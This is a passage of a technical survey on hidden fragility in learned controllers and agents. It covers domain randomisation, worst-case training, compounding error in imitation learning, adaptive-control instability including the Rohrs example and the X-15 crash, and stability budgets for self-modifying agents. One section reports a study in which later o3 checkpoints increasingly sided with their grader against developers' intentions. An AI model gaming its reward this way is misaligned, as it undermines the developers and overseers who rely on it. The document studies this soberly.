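The Go programs fit most of the definition of hidden fragility. It is harder to say whether the change that defeats them is small, because there is no agreed measure of distance between opponents. Attackers also need to query the program many times, whereas a motor can weaken by itself.

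### Varying the plant during training

Domain randomisation extends Venkataraman and Seiler's repair to other properties of the plant. The trainer randomly draws quantities such as masses, friction and delays for each simulated run, and rewards the policy for its average performance across runs.

An average can hide failure on some of those plants, whereas Wei and colleagues required success in at least 90% of trials on each one. Domain randomisation had mixed results in their tests. The walker became robust to all four changes, but its reward fell below the target for speed. The hopper passed none of its tests, even after two million training steps. A humanoid policy trained with varied physics, pushes, noise and delay withstood 100-newton pushes in 95% of trials, compared with 67.5% for the best controller the agents wrote. But this policy walked at only 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second under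 noise and delay.

A policy with memory can also lose the robustness that randomising the simulator was meant to provide. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that draw an uncertain parameter once and keep it fixed for the whole run. At first the policy has to choose actions that suit many values, but it learns more about the drawn value from each observation and gradually specialises. It is then no longer robust if the real parameter changes.

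Their simplest example is an investor who does not know an asset's average return. Let τ² be the variance of the parameter across runs and σ² the variance of each observation around it. After t observations, the remaining variance is

τ² / (1 + t·τ²/σ²).

If the two variances are equal, 99 observations remove 99% of the uncertainty. The policy gives all these observations equal weight because the average return never changed in training. If the return stays above its usual level for 100 steps and then falls equally far below it, the policy's estimate will take about another 100 steps to get back to the usual level.

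Mueller and colleagues recommend "stationary ambiguity", meaning that the simulator should not make the policy steadily more certain over time. One way to do this is to redraw the parameter at each step with a small probability. The trainer also lets the policy observe the process for a while before it has to act, so that it does not start with unusually high uncertainty. In the investment example, a policy trained with a changing parameter earned less before the switch because it committed less strongly to its estimate, but it adjusted much faster afterwards and earned substantially more over the whole run. In a larger study of hedging (trading to offset the risk of a financial contract), policies trained under stationary ambiguity also did better on real market data.

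The mathematics covers processes that the controller observes but cannot affect, such as market prices in the model. In a feedback loop, the policy's own actions can also reveal the plant's gain, so the same loss of robustness seems likely, but the paper does not prove it. Venkataraman and Seiler's policy avoids the problem because it is a fixed linear rule that cannot specialise during a run, so its margins stay the same.

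More varied training may have a different drawback for language models. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where a model does what it expects its grader to reward. A habit that helps on only one kind of task gets less practice as the variety grows, while attention to the grader can help on every task.

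An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. Even when reward-seeking was rare at first, it could dominate after training if the training was varied enough. For each tenfold drop in its initial probability, the variety needed for it to dominate grew by a roughly constant factor.

Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports tests of four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the study, concludes that reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they expect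 a higher reward.

That experiment followed a single training run and did not vary the mix of tasks separately, so it does not test the prediction about variety. The prediction also applies less directly to a robot trained with varied friction, because its reward rule stays the same. If the prediction holds for language-model agents, training on many kinds of tasks could make them less sensitive to changes in the task but more sensitive to what they believe about the grader.

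### Optimising for the worst case

A trainer can optimise for the worst plant in a set instead of the average. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states. A robust Markov decision process replaces each fixed reward or probability with a range, and the trainer looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those ranges.

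The calculation is manageable when the uncertainty is "rectangular", meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. An algorithm can then work backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, choosing the worst values separately at each point. In a real plant, one unknown quantity often affects many probabilities at once, so the rectangular worst case may combine values that could never occur together, which makes the policy too cautious. As with the structured singular value, the answer depends on which errors the analyst allows to occur together.

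*Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) points out another drawback of average and worst-case objectives, which is that either can favour a policy that does far worse than necessary under one of the models. For example, suppose policy A would earn 10 under one model and 1.9 under another, while policy B would earn 2 under both. The worst-case rule chooses B, giving up 8 under the first model to gain 0.1 under the second.

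Song and Marrero instead limit the loss under each model, measured against the best policy for that model. This is much harder to compute. Even when the uncertainty is rectangular, finding a model under which the loss exceeds the limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They therefore use bounds they can calculate, and accept a recommendation only if the bounds prove that it meets the limit.

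They tested the method on treatments for high blood pressure, using uncertain forecasts of patients' future blood pressure and cholesterol. They aimed to offer doctors a choice of treatments without losing more than 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. Among 32 million US adults with more than one permissible treatment, the method certified a choice for 93.6%. When it ignored the uncertainty, its recommendations met the limit for only 0.2%. The patients' future readings and outcomes come from models, so these figures are not clinical results.

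In adversarial training, a second learner, the adversary, searches for the worst case by experiment, disturbing the policy while it trains, much like the opponent in the game interpretation of H-infinity control. Training the adversary takes extra computing and trial runs. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training an estimate of how much reward the policy would earn if every action were off by the worst amount up to a limit ε. If actions never exceed 1 in size, this also covers errors in the plant's gain of up to ε, because such an error shifts an action by at most ε.

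The policy is then trained for both ordinary reward and reward under the worst disturbance. Nie and colleagues found that a change that improves one can worsen the other. Their method then removes the conflicting part of the change for each goal before combining the two. In their experiments on simulated robots, the policies became more robust and kept their ordinary performance. However, the algorithm uses a learned estimate of the worst disturbance, so a more damaging one within the same limit may exist. The Go results show how much an attacker can gain by continuing to search.

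### Networks that cannot destabilise the nominal plant

The remaining approach restricts the kind of policy that training can produce. Barbara and colleagues start from a working controller and run a copy of the nominal model alongside the plant. The learned part of the policy responds only to "surprises", the differences between what the model predicts and what the sensors measure. In the one-number loop, with u as the correction and w as an outside disturbance, the surprise is

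s(t+1) = w(t) − (m − 1)·u(t).

When m is 1, the surprise contains only the disturbance, so the learned part receives nothing that depends on its own actions. It therefore adds no new feedback loop, and as long as it is stable itself, it cannot make the plant unstable. The idea dates from the 1970s and is named after Dante Youla.

Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network as the learned part. Such a network is stable whatever its weights, so standard training methods can adjust them freely. On Doyle's plant, the combination, which they call a Youla-REN, reached a near-optimal cost and stayed stable in long tests at every stage of training.

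That guarantee does not cover errors in the plant's gain. For a linear plant, this type of policy can represent every linear controller that stabilises the nominal model, including Doyle's LQG controller with its tiny margin. Training for a near-optimal cost pushes the policy towards that controller.

If m is wrong, part of each action comes back as a surprise, so the learned part forms a loop. The designer then has to use the small-gain theorem to limit the learned part's gain. In the one-number loop with k = 1 and an error in m of up to 10% either way, that gain has to stay below 4.5.

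Barbara and colleagues applied such a limit to a pole on a cart, with the pole's mass anywhere between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. The limited Youla-REN was stable over the whole range. Its performance came very close to that of a fixed LQG controller designed with knowledge of the true mass. A more conventional network, added to the same starting controller without a limit, became unstable at low masses when tests ran longer than the training runs. When they used the small-gain theorem to limit that kind of policy, it stayed stable but performed much worse. It responded to the measurements rather than the surprises, and the measurements depend much more strongly on the policy's actions, so its gain had to be much smaller.

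The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear plants when the controller cannot measure the whole state. Unknown disturbances can then keep nearby runs apart, although the distance between them stays bounded. The method also needs a good model to predict the measurements and a starting controller that stabilises every plant in the range. The designer therefore has to solve the robustness problem before training, and training then improves performance.

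## Policies trained by copying a teacher

A policy trained on reward acts during training, so its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes. In imitation learning, the policy instead learns from recordings of a teacher, which may be a person, an existing controller or a larger AI model. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the student policy learns to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. Its imitation error is the average difference between its action and the teacher's in the states that the teacher visited.

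The one-number loop shows why a small imitation error can mislead. A teacher with k = 1 removes the whole error in one step, so if its runs start on target, the recordings contain only zero errors and zero corrections, with no examples of recovery. A student with k = 2.5 matches these recordings perfectly. In use, however, that student multiplies any deviation by −1.5 at each step, so after 17 steps a deviation of 0.001 has grown to about 1.

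Researchers call this growth "compounding error." The student drifts slightly off the teacher's path and reaches states the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes and drifts further.

### How fast the error can grow

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that compounding error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the plant and the teacher are both well behaved. In their setting, states and actions are continuous, and the teacher always takes the same action in the same state. The learner receives n recordings of H steps each. It does not know the plant's equations and cannot experiment or ask the teacher for more recordings.

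They assume a very strong form of stability, in which two nearby runs of the plant converge exponentially fast, both under the teacher's control and with no control. They also assume that the plant and teacher are smooth, with limits on how steeply their outputs change and how sharply those outputs curve.

For some families of such problems, a learner can bring the imitation error down to roughly ε, a number that shrinks as n grows. Yet for any method that produces smooth, deterministic students, at least one problem in the family makes the error in use at least a constant times

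1.05ᴴ × ε,

up to a ceiling. The error in use is the student's extra cost compared with the teacher. The ceiling is lower for students with steeper or more sharply curved responses. Over 100 steps, the first factor is about 130. If ε falls in proportion to 1/n, a task that is 100 steps longer therefore needs about 130 times as many recordings to keep the bound at the same level.

The result depends on the kind of policy, not on how the learner finds it. It covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer the teacher's reward from the recordings, and reinforcement learning on recorded data, even if the learner knows the cost function. It also covers students that add random noise with the same spread in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the large errors are not confined to a few unlucky runs.

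If the plant can be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2ᴴ, and no type of policy, even one with memory, avoids it in the worst case. The proof needs a plant with enough state variables, but the number required grows only logarithmically with H.

### Two plants with identical recordings

The proof for stable plants uses two plants that the learner cannot tell apart. In one version, each plant has two state variables, x and y, and two actions, u and v.

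| | Next x | Next y | Its teacher's u | Its teacher's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.75x + v | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.75x |
| Plant 2 | −0.875x + 0.75y + u | v | 0.875x − 0.75y | 0 |

Both plants settle to zero without control, and each teacher brings its own plant to zero in one step. But each teacher makes x grow by a factor of 2.375 at every step when it controls the other teacher's plant.

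Suppose that every recording starts with x = 0. Both teachers then choose u = −0.75y and v = 0, and both plants go straight to zero, so the recordings are identical. A linear student that copies them has the form u = a·x − 0.75y, but the recordings don't determine a. Each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a on plant 1 and by a − 0.875 on plant 2. Plant 1 is stable only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and plant 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, lets the magnitude of x grow by about 19% a step on either plant.

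A student that did nothing would be stable on both plants, but it would be a poor copy. Plant 1 settles by itself only because y pulls x back. Copying the teacher's response to y cancels that pull, so the student must also copy the teacher's response to x, which does not appear in any recording. The coefficients of x, 1.5 and −0.875, differ by more than 2, the limit that Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier found for controllers without memory.

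If x stayed exactly at zero, the wrong value of a would do no harm. The full construction therefore adds a second region of states, where the teacher's action follows a curved function that the student can only approximate. From there, the teacher's action brings x exactly to zero, but the student's leaves a small deviation, which starts to grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on this construction. As training went on, the behaviour-cloned policies did worse when controlling the plant, even though their error on held-out recordings kept falling. Random actions caused larger errors at first but did better than the learned policies in the long run, because the plant damped the effects of the random actions.

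### What can prevent it

Better recordings are one remedy. Simple behaviour cloning is enough if the recorded states spread smoothly over a region around the teacher's path. Adding random noise to the teacher's actions is one way to get such recordings. If the imitation error is already small, the bound on the error in use is proportional to H times the imitation error, even for plants that are unstable without control. In the two-plant example, a single recording that starts away from x = 0 would reveal the missing response.

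The student can also act while the teacher supplies the right action for each state the student reaches. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that this method requires the teacher to be available at all times. If the plant's equations are known, a third option is to search only among student policies that stabilise the plant, although the search may be slow.

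Other remedies change the type of policy. With action chunking, a common technique in robotics, the student chooses several actions in advance and carries them out without observing the state. This opens the feedback loop for a few steps, during which a stable plant damps the error. In the experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, the error did not grow exponentially when students used chunks of four or eight actions.

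Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better than behaviour cloning. The spread of their actions can vary with the state, which can help in a simple plant where the next x is either 2x + u or −2x + u and the student doesn't know the sign. With a smooth deterministic student, a small error at least doubles at every step under one of the two signs. If the student instead tosses a coin at each step to choose between u = 2x and u = −2x, the error vanishes for good half the time and otherwise quadruples. If the error starts at 0.0001 and the damage from any run cannot exceed 1, the average damage never rises above 0.01, although an occasional run goes badly wrong. A student with memory could avoid even those bad runs by working out the sign from the first step.

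Simchowitz and colleagues show that this particular construction does not work against such policies, but they leave open when such policies help in general. Their theorem on unstable plants shows that the choice of policy alone cannot solve the problem in every case.

### Language models choose from a list

A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. This makes a large difference when a student copies a teacher, because the student can match a choice from a fixed list exactly.

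Suppose the student's choice differs from the teacher's in a fraction ε of steps, measured on the teacher's runs. Until the first mismatch, the student follows the teacher's path. A run of H steps has Hε mismatches on average, and each can spoil at most H steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most H²ε. Simchowitz and colleagues trace this kind of polynomial bound to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. They also cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues showing that the length of the task may do no harm when the student minimises log-loss, the usual training objective for language models.

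The argument fails at its first step when actions are continuous. A student can match the teacher's actions to within a tiny error and still never output exactly the same numbers, so its mismatch rate is 100%.

The exponential lower bound therefore does not apply to a language-model agent that chooses between clicks, commands or words. But a polynomial bound can still permit total failure. If the agent differs from its teacher in 1% of steps on a 100-step task, H²ε is 100, so the bound allows failure at every step.

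Some agents also write numbers, such as an order quantity, a price or a dose. Rounding continuous actions to a list of allowed values does not remove the risk, because Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds imply that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. Suppose the agent that keeps a shop stocked learned from a human manager's orders, and its orders usually differ from the manager's by a few units. Its mismatch rate is then high, so the polynomial bound gives no useful assurance, and the loop through the shop behaves more like one with continuous actions.

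### Copying a safe teacher on unfamiliar tasks

Compounding error can occur on a single task. A student may also copy its teacher well on the recorded tasks but badly on others. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this problem is worse when the teacher acts safely, because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way.

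Their theory concerns a linear plant with a quadratic cost. The task is the set of weights on the state, Q. For each task, the unsafe teacher uses the LQR controller, and the safe teacher uses the H-infinity controller, which guards against the worst disturbance. Each teacher is therefore a map from tasks to controllers. Slutzky and colleagues compare the steepness of the two maps, meaning the largest change in the controller per unit change in the task. (The technical term is the Lipschitz constant.)

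They prove that the safe map's steepness is at least a certain factor times the LQR map's. For a plant with one variable, where the next x is a·x + b·u plus a disturbance and the cost is q·x² + r·u², that factor is

1 / (a·(2 + 4b²/r)), for a positive.

With a = 0.1 and b = r = 1, the factor is 1.67. It grows without limit as a approaches zero, but it can exceed 1 only if a is below one half. The theorem therefore guarantees a steeper safe map only for plants whose deviations at least halve at each step without control. It also requires the plant's matrices to be symmetric and commute, so the plant splits into separate one-variable plants. In simulations of random four-variable plants that did not have to meet these conditions, the safe map was still consistently steeper.

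In the one-variable case, which can be solved completely, the safe map is steeper by a factor of exactly 1 + 1/a. For the plant with a = 0.1, that factor is 11, and the table gives the strength k of each controller, u = −k·x.

| Task weight q | LQR | H-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The H-infinity controller's strength rises linearly with q until q = 0.09, where it cancels the whole deviation in one step, and stays constant for larger q. If the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 91% of them have the same safe controller, and the controllers for the rest lie on a line that two examples determine. The map from task to safe controller is eleven times as steep but, if anything, easier to learn. The steep stretch in Slutzky and colleagues' proof is a straight line of this kind.

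If a learner knows only how steep a map is, that steepness limits how far the learner can safely extrapolate. But steepness does not determine how hard a particular map is to learn, and Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they use it as a stand-in for generalisation. Direct evidence that safe behaviour generalises worse has to come from their experiments.

### Three experiments with safe and unsafe teachers

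In each experiment, Slutzky and colleagues trained one student on a safe teacher and another on an unsafe one, then compared each student's actions with its teacher's. For the linear plant and the quadcopter, the table gives the squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action. For the language model, it gives the percentage of actions that did not match the teacher's exactly.

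| Setting | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, 10 variables | Safe | 0.02 | 40 |
| | Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden zones | 0.006 | 1.4 |
| | Safe, withstands pushes | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| | Unsafe | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA-3.2 agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The gap is widest for the linear plant, where the students learned from actions on 800 tasks. The gap remained when students learned directly from the teachers' controllers for 64,000 tasks, with errors on new tasks of 12.7% for the safe teacher and 0.14% for the unsafe one. Part of the gap may come from the choice of safe teacher. In a plant with several variables, the most exposed variable can determine the worst case, so controllers that treat the other variables differently can be equally safe. The students copied one such controller,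 and another might vary less from task to task.

The quadcopter had to fly to one of 40 target positions, 30 of which appeared in training. One safe teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes, and the other withstood pushes of up to 20% of the craft's weight. The students received the craft's state and the target, but not the positions of the cubes. On a new route, a student could not know about a cube that no recorded flight had avoided, so some of its error there comes from missing information. The missing cube positions do not explain the result for pushes, where the error on new tasks was still about eight times the unsafe student's.

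In the third experiment, the student was a small LLaMA-3.2 model with one billion parameters, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both entered and updated customer records through a web browser, with 24 kinds of task for training and 6 for testing. The safe teacher's instructions included rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. The student never saw these rules, so the experiment tests whether a small model can infer rules from examples, which is harder than following written rules on a new task.

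The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Warnings are free text, and one worded differently from the teacher's counts as an error, whereas most other actions are clicks or form entries with little room for variation. The safe teacher's recordings contained 14% more actions than the unsafe teacher's because of its safety steps. All three experiments measure disagreement with the teacher, not accidents or broken rules.

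Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they study only imitation, and that other ways of training for safety may give different results. Their theory covers disturbances but not forbidden states, and assumes unlimited data on the training tasks. They conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough to make agents safe on the rest. The experiments better support a more modest conclusion, that an agent's competence on new tasks is weak evidence that it will do them safely.

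### Constraints on the student

Another approach limits what the student can learn, so that the loop stays stable even where the student copies the teacher poorly. *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Robust Dynamic Output Feedback* (Strong, LoCicero and Bridgeman, 2022) does this with dissipativity, the energy-like property behind the small-gain and passivity theorems. The student is a linear controller that acts on an estimate of the state. Training minimises the student's imitation error while constraining how its outputs relate to its inputs. In the main cases this problem is convex, and a solution always exists if the estimator is stable by itself.

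Their first plant is a chain of four masses joined by springs and dampers, with forces as inputs and velocities as measurements. Such a chain is passive however stiff the springs are, so a student constrained to be passive will stabilise it even if the model is inaccurate. They tested 50 random chains whose true parameters differed from the nominal ones by 50%. With a single recording, the unconstrained student stabilised 70% of the chains and the passive student stabilised all of them. With more recordings, the unconstrained student also stabilised all of them.

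A constraint that relies on an inaccurate model can be worse than having no constraint. Strong and colleagues also tried a student that had to be stable on the nominal model. With 25 recordings and parameter errors of 25%, it was stable on only 77.5% of another set of chains, and with larger errors, it was stable on even fewer. The passive student and the unconstrained one stayed stable throughout.

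Al Makdah and colleagues instead cap how steeply the student's action can change with the measured state, which limits the effect of sensor errors. In their experiments, a tighter cap made students more robust to such errors but worse when the measurements were accurate. Smoothness alone cannot prevent compounding error, because Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound applies to smooth students. Al Makdah and colleagues can give a guarantee partly because their recordings start from points throughout the region of interest and so include examples of the teacher recovering.

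No constraint removes the choice in the two-plant example. A smooth student without memory that is stable on both plants must respond to y differently from the teacher, so it copies the teacher less well. Dissipativity also requires the plant to have a property that holds however wrong the model is. Physical laws guarantee such a property for masses and springs if the loop has no delay, but not for a customer or a code base.

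## Agents that change themselves while they run

Most of the policies described so far stop learning before deployment. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its own settings during operation, usually because its designer knows the plant poorly or expects it to change. The controller can adapt if the plant's gain drifts, but this doesn't necessarily remove hidden fragility, because the adjustment is a second feedback loop around the first and can also go unstable.

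### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive schemes would make a plant follow a chosen model even when the plant's constants were unknown. According to Safonov and Fan, the "robustness revolution" reached adaptive control that year, when studies at MIT found that the standard schemes had almost no tolerance for model error. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) gives the example now named after Charles Rohrs.

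The designer believes the plant is 2/(s + 1), a single lag, and wants it to respond to commands like the faster lag 3/(s + 3). For a command r and a measured output y, the control action is

u = c·r − K·y.

The designer doesn't know the right values of c and K, so the controller adjusts them. If e is the measured output minus the output of the desired model, the rules are

K′ = y·e and c′ = −r·e.

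If the plant really is 2/(s + 1), then K = 1 and c = 1.5 give a perfect match.

The stability proof uses the passivity theorem. The adjustment rules form a passive block, and the rest of the loop is also passive if it never shifts the phase of a sine wave by more than a quarter of a cycle. A single lag meets that condition, so the loop is stable however strong the adjustments are.

The real plant in the example has a factor that the model omits, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). This factor leaves slow signals unchanged and responds about 15 times as fast as the lag in the model. But at 16.1 radians per second the complete plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so the proof no longer applies. With adaptation switched off, the omission would do little harm, because K starts at 0.65 and the loop with a fixed K remains stable until K reaches about 17.0.

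The small-gain theorem cannot replace the lost proof, because the adjustment rules have infinite gain. They multiply two signals and add up the product over time. When both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product usually has a constant part, and its sum grows forever. Rohrs and colleagues simulated several cases:

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
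| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | K drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3 | K drifts until the loop is unstable |

In the first case, the half-cycle delay makes the adjustments reinforce the oscillation. The loop failed while K and c were still well inside the range where a controller that held them fixed would have been stable.

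In the last case there is no command, so the desired output is zero, e equals y, and K′ = y². A square is never negative, so K can only rise. The disturbance of 3 leaves a measured output of about 3/(1 + 2K), which shrinks as K grows but never reaches zero. If the output keeps up with the slow change in K, K passes 17.0 after about 800 seconds, by which time the measured output has fallen from 1.30 to 0.09. An operator who watched only the error would see it shrink steadily for more than ten minutes before the system became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and halving it makes the drift take four times as long.

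### How general the failure is, and how to repair it

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods of control, because every plant has fast dynamics that its model omits and is subject to disturbances. They had found the same weaknesses in discrete-time schemes, including the self-tuning regulator of Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark. They also corrected errors that two colleagues had found in the group's earlier simulations.

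The paper started a long argument, and Åström published a commentary on it in 1985. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. In *Rohrs examples and robustness of simple adaptive control*, Bar-Kana (1990) argues that unmodelled dynamics are not necessarily to blame, and that certain simple adaptive controllers stay stable over the same range of gains as fixed ones. His argument fits the slow drift, where the loop fails because K leaves the safe range, but not the first simulation, where the gains were still inside that range.

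The drift can occur in any plant where an error persists and the rule keeps adding to the gain. But it depends on using the rule unmodified, and the rule is easy to modify. The table shows the effect of several repairs in the case with no command, using the same slow approximation.

| Adjustment rule | What happens to K when the disturbance is 3 | Constant disturbances that still make the loop unstable |
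|---|---|---|
| Original, K′ = y² | passes 17.0 after about 800 seconds | any |
| Ten times slower | passes 17.0 after about 8,000 seconds | any |
| Dead zone: no adjustment while y is between −0.5 and 0.5 | stops at 2.5 | above about 17.5 |
| Leakage: K′ = y² − 0.1K | settles at 2.5 | above about 46 |
| Upper limit of 5 on K | stops at 5 | none |

Each repair needs some knowledge that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary. To choose a dead zone, the designer must know roughly how large the disturbances are, and the controller then leaves errors of that size uncorrected. Leakage can make K decay during a quiet period, and on an unstable plant, which always needs some feedback, the error can then start growing again. To set an upper limit, the designer must know a safe range for the gain. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a smooth version of this limit is robust to unmodelled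 dynamics in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, but only for linear plants whose whole state the controller can measure.

Another repair, persistent excitation, keeps the command varied enough that wrong gains cause visible errors, which the loop uses to correct them. Without it, an adaptive loop can show what Anderson calls bursting. The gains drift while the command varies too little to reveal that they are wrong, the loop briefly goes unstable, and the resulting swings provide the information needed to correct the gains. The variation has to be slow enough to avoid frequencies like 16.1 radians per second, where it would make the loop unstable.

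Slower adaptation gives people more time to notice a drift, but it isn't safe by itself. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) discuss an instability in the slow adjustment process and a separate criterion for avoiding it. Roughly, the criterion is that most of the signal's power must lie at frequencies where the loop shifts the phase by less than a quarter of a cycle.

### The loss of an X-15

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 experimental rocket aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only fatal flight accident of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

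Honeywell's MH-96, the X-15's adaptive flight control system, compared the aircraft's pitch and roll rates with those of a simple model of the desired response and used a high gain to make them agree. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a set size. Over 65 flights, this gave pilots nearly the same response in thin and dense air without needing accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics. But the gain sometimes exceeded its critical value in flight, and mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation then produced divergent motions.

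In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to arcing in the motor of an experiment, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system one minute after launch. Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance. He later entered a spin and came out of it into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate. The system drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and the aircraft started to break up after another 17 seconds. They attribute the breakup to the loads from this oscillation, and judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the first malfunctions appeared.

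Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced much of the crash sequence in simulation by assuming that one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness. A modern adaptive controller, designed to account for the actuator limits, completed the manoeuvre. Such a failure could have led to the crash, but the assumed loss was a guess, and the simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never came out of its spin.

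The adaptive system contributed to the accident but did not start it. Its policy of running near the stability limit helped to destroy the aircraft once something else had gone wrong. The accident was not a case of Rohrs's slow drift. Engineers did not abandon adaptive control afterward. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive control system planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

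### Memory as an adjustment rule

A language-model agent can change its behaviour while it runs without changing its weights, for example by writing notes that it reads before later decisions. Suppose the agent that keeps a shop stocked writes itself a note after every shortfall, saying to correct more firmly next time. In the one-number loop, each note raises k by 0.01 times the square of the error. If customers buy one unit a day more than the agent forecasts, the shortfall settles near 1/k.

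When k starts at 0.5, the shortfall is 2 units. The shortfall shrinks as the notes accumulate, so the agent appears to be learning. After about 260 days, k passes 2 and the stock begins to swing more and more widely. If deliveries arrive a day late, the limit on k drops from 2 to 1, and k reaches it after about 29 days.

This example reproduces Rohrs's drift in a shop, but it is only a calculation. A capable agent might notice that demand has risen and correct its forecast, which would remove the shortfall without changing k. It might also notice the swings and make a note to correct less. Whether memory makes the loop safer depends on which lesson the agent draws, and we can't tell which from a record of falling errors.

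### Five levels of authority

Eslami and Yu distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency. An autonomous system acts without help but may follow a fixed rule. They define agency as the authority to change that rule while the system runs. They divide agency into five levels, each including the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent can change while it runs | New way to lose stability |
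|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Delay in sensing or computing |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Adapting too fast |
| 3 | Which controller, tool or goal it uses, from a fixed list | Switching too often |
| 4 | How its components connect, such as adding a planner | Rearranging them too often |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | Revising them too fast |

Switching between controllers can destabilise a loop even when the loop is stable under each controller alone. For example, suppose a plant has two errors, x and y. At each step, controller A sets x to twice y and y to zero, while controller B sets y to twice x and x to zero. Either controller removes both errors if used for two steps in a row. But if an agent starts with x = 0 and y = 1 and alternates between the controllers, beginning with A, the remaining error doubles at every step. The remedy is a minimum dwell time, which requires the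 agent to keep each controller for a set time before switching, and two steps are enough in this example.

Eslami and Yu combine these effects in one condition. It uses a storage function V, like the one in dissipativity, that measures how far the system is from its target. While the agent changes nothing, V must shrink at a rate of at least γ. A change of controller can multiply V by up to ν, because a state that is close to the target by one controller's measure may be far from it by another's. If such changes happen every τ seconds on average, they add growth at a rate of (ln ν)/τ. The loop is stable if

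γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βD + (ln ν)/τ + (ln ν′)/τ′.

Here ρ is the maximum speed of adaptation, η the maximum speed at which goals and design change, and D the total delay from sensing, reasoning and tools. The last term covers rearrangements of the agent's components. L₁, L₂ and β measure how strongly each effect weakens stability. Eslami and Yu call the condition a stability budget because all the mechanisms use up part of the same γ.

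In the paper's example, γ is 0.609, L₁ is 0.8, β is 2.5 and ν is 2.2. Suppose the agent adapts at a speed of 0.3, has a delay of 0.1 seconds and switches every 3 seconds. Adaptation, delay and switching then contribute 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26. Any two of them fit within the budget of 0.609, but all three add up to 0.75, so a tester who tried them singly or in pairs would miss the problem. Exceeding the budget doesn't prove that the loop is unstable, because staying within it is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

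### What the simulations test

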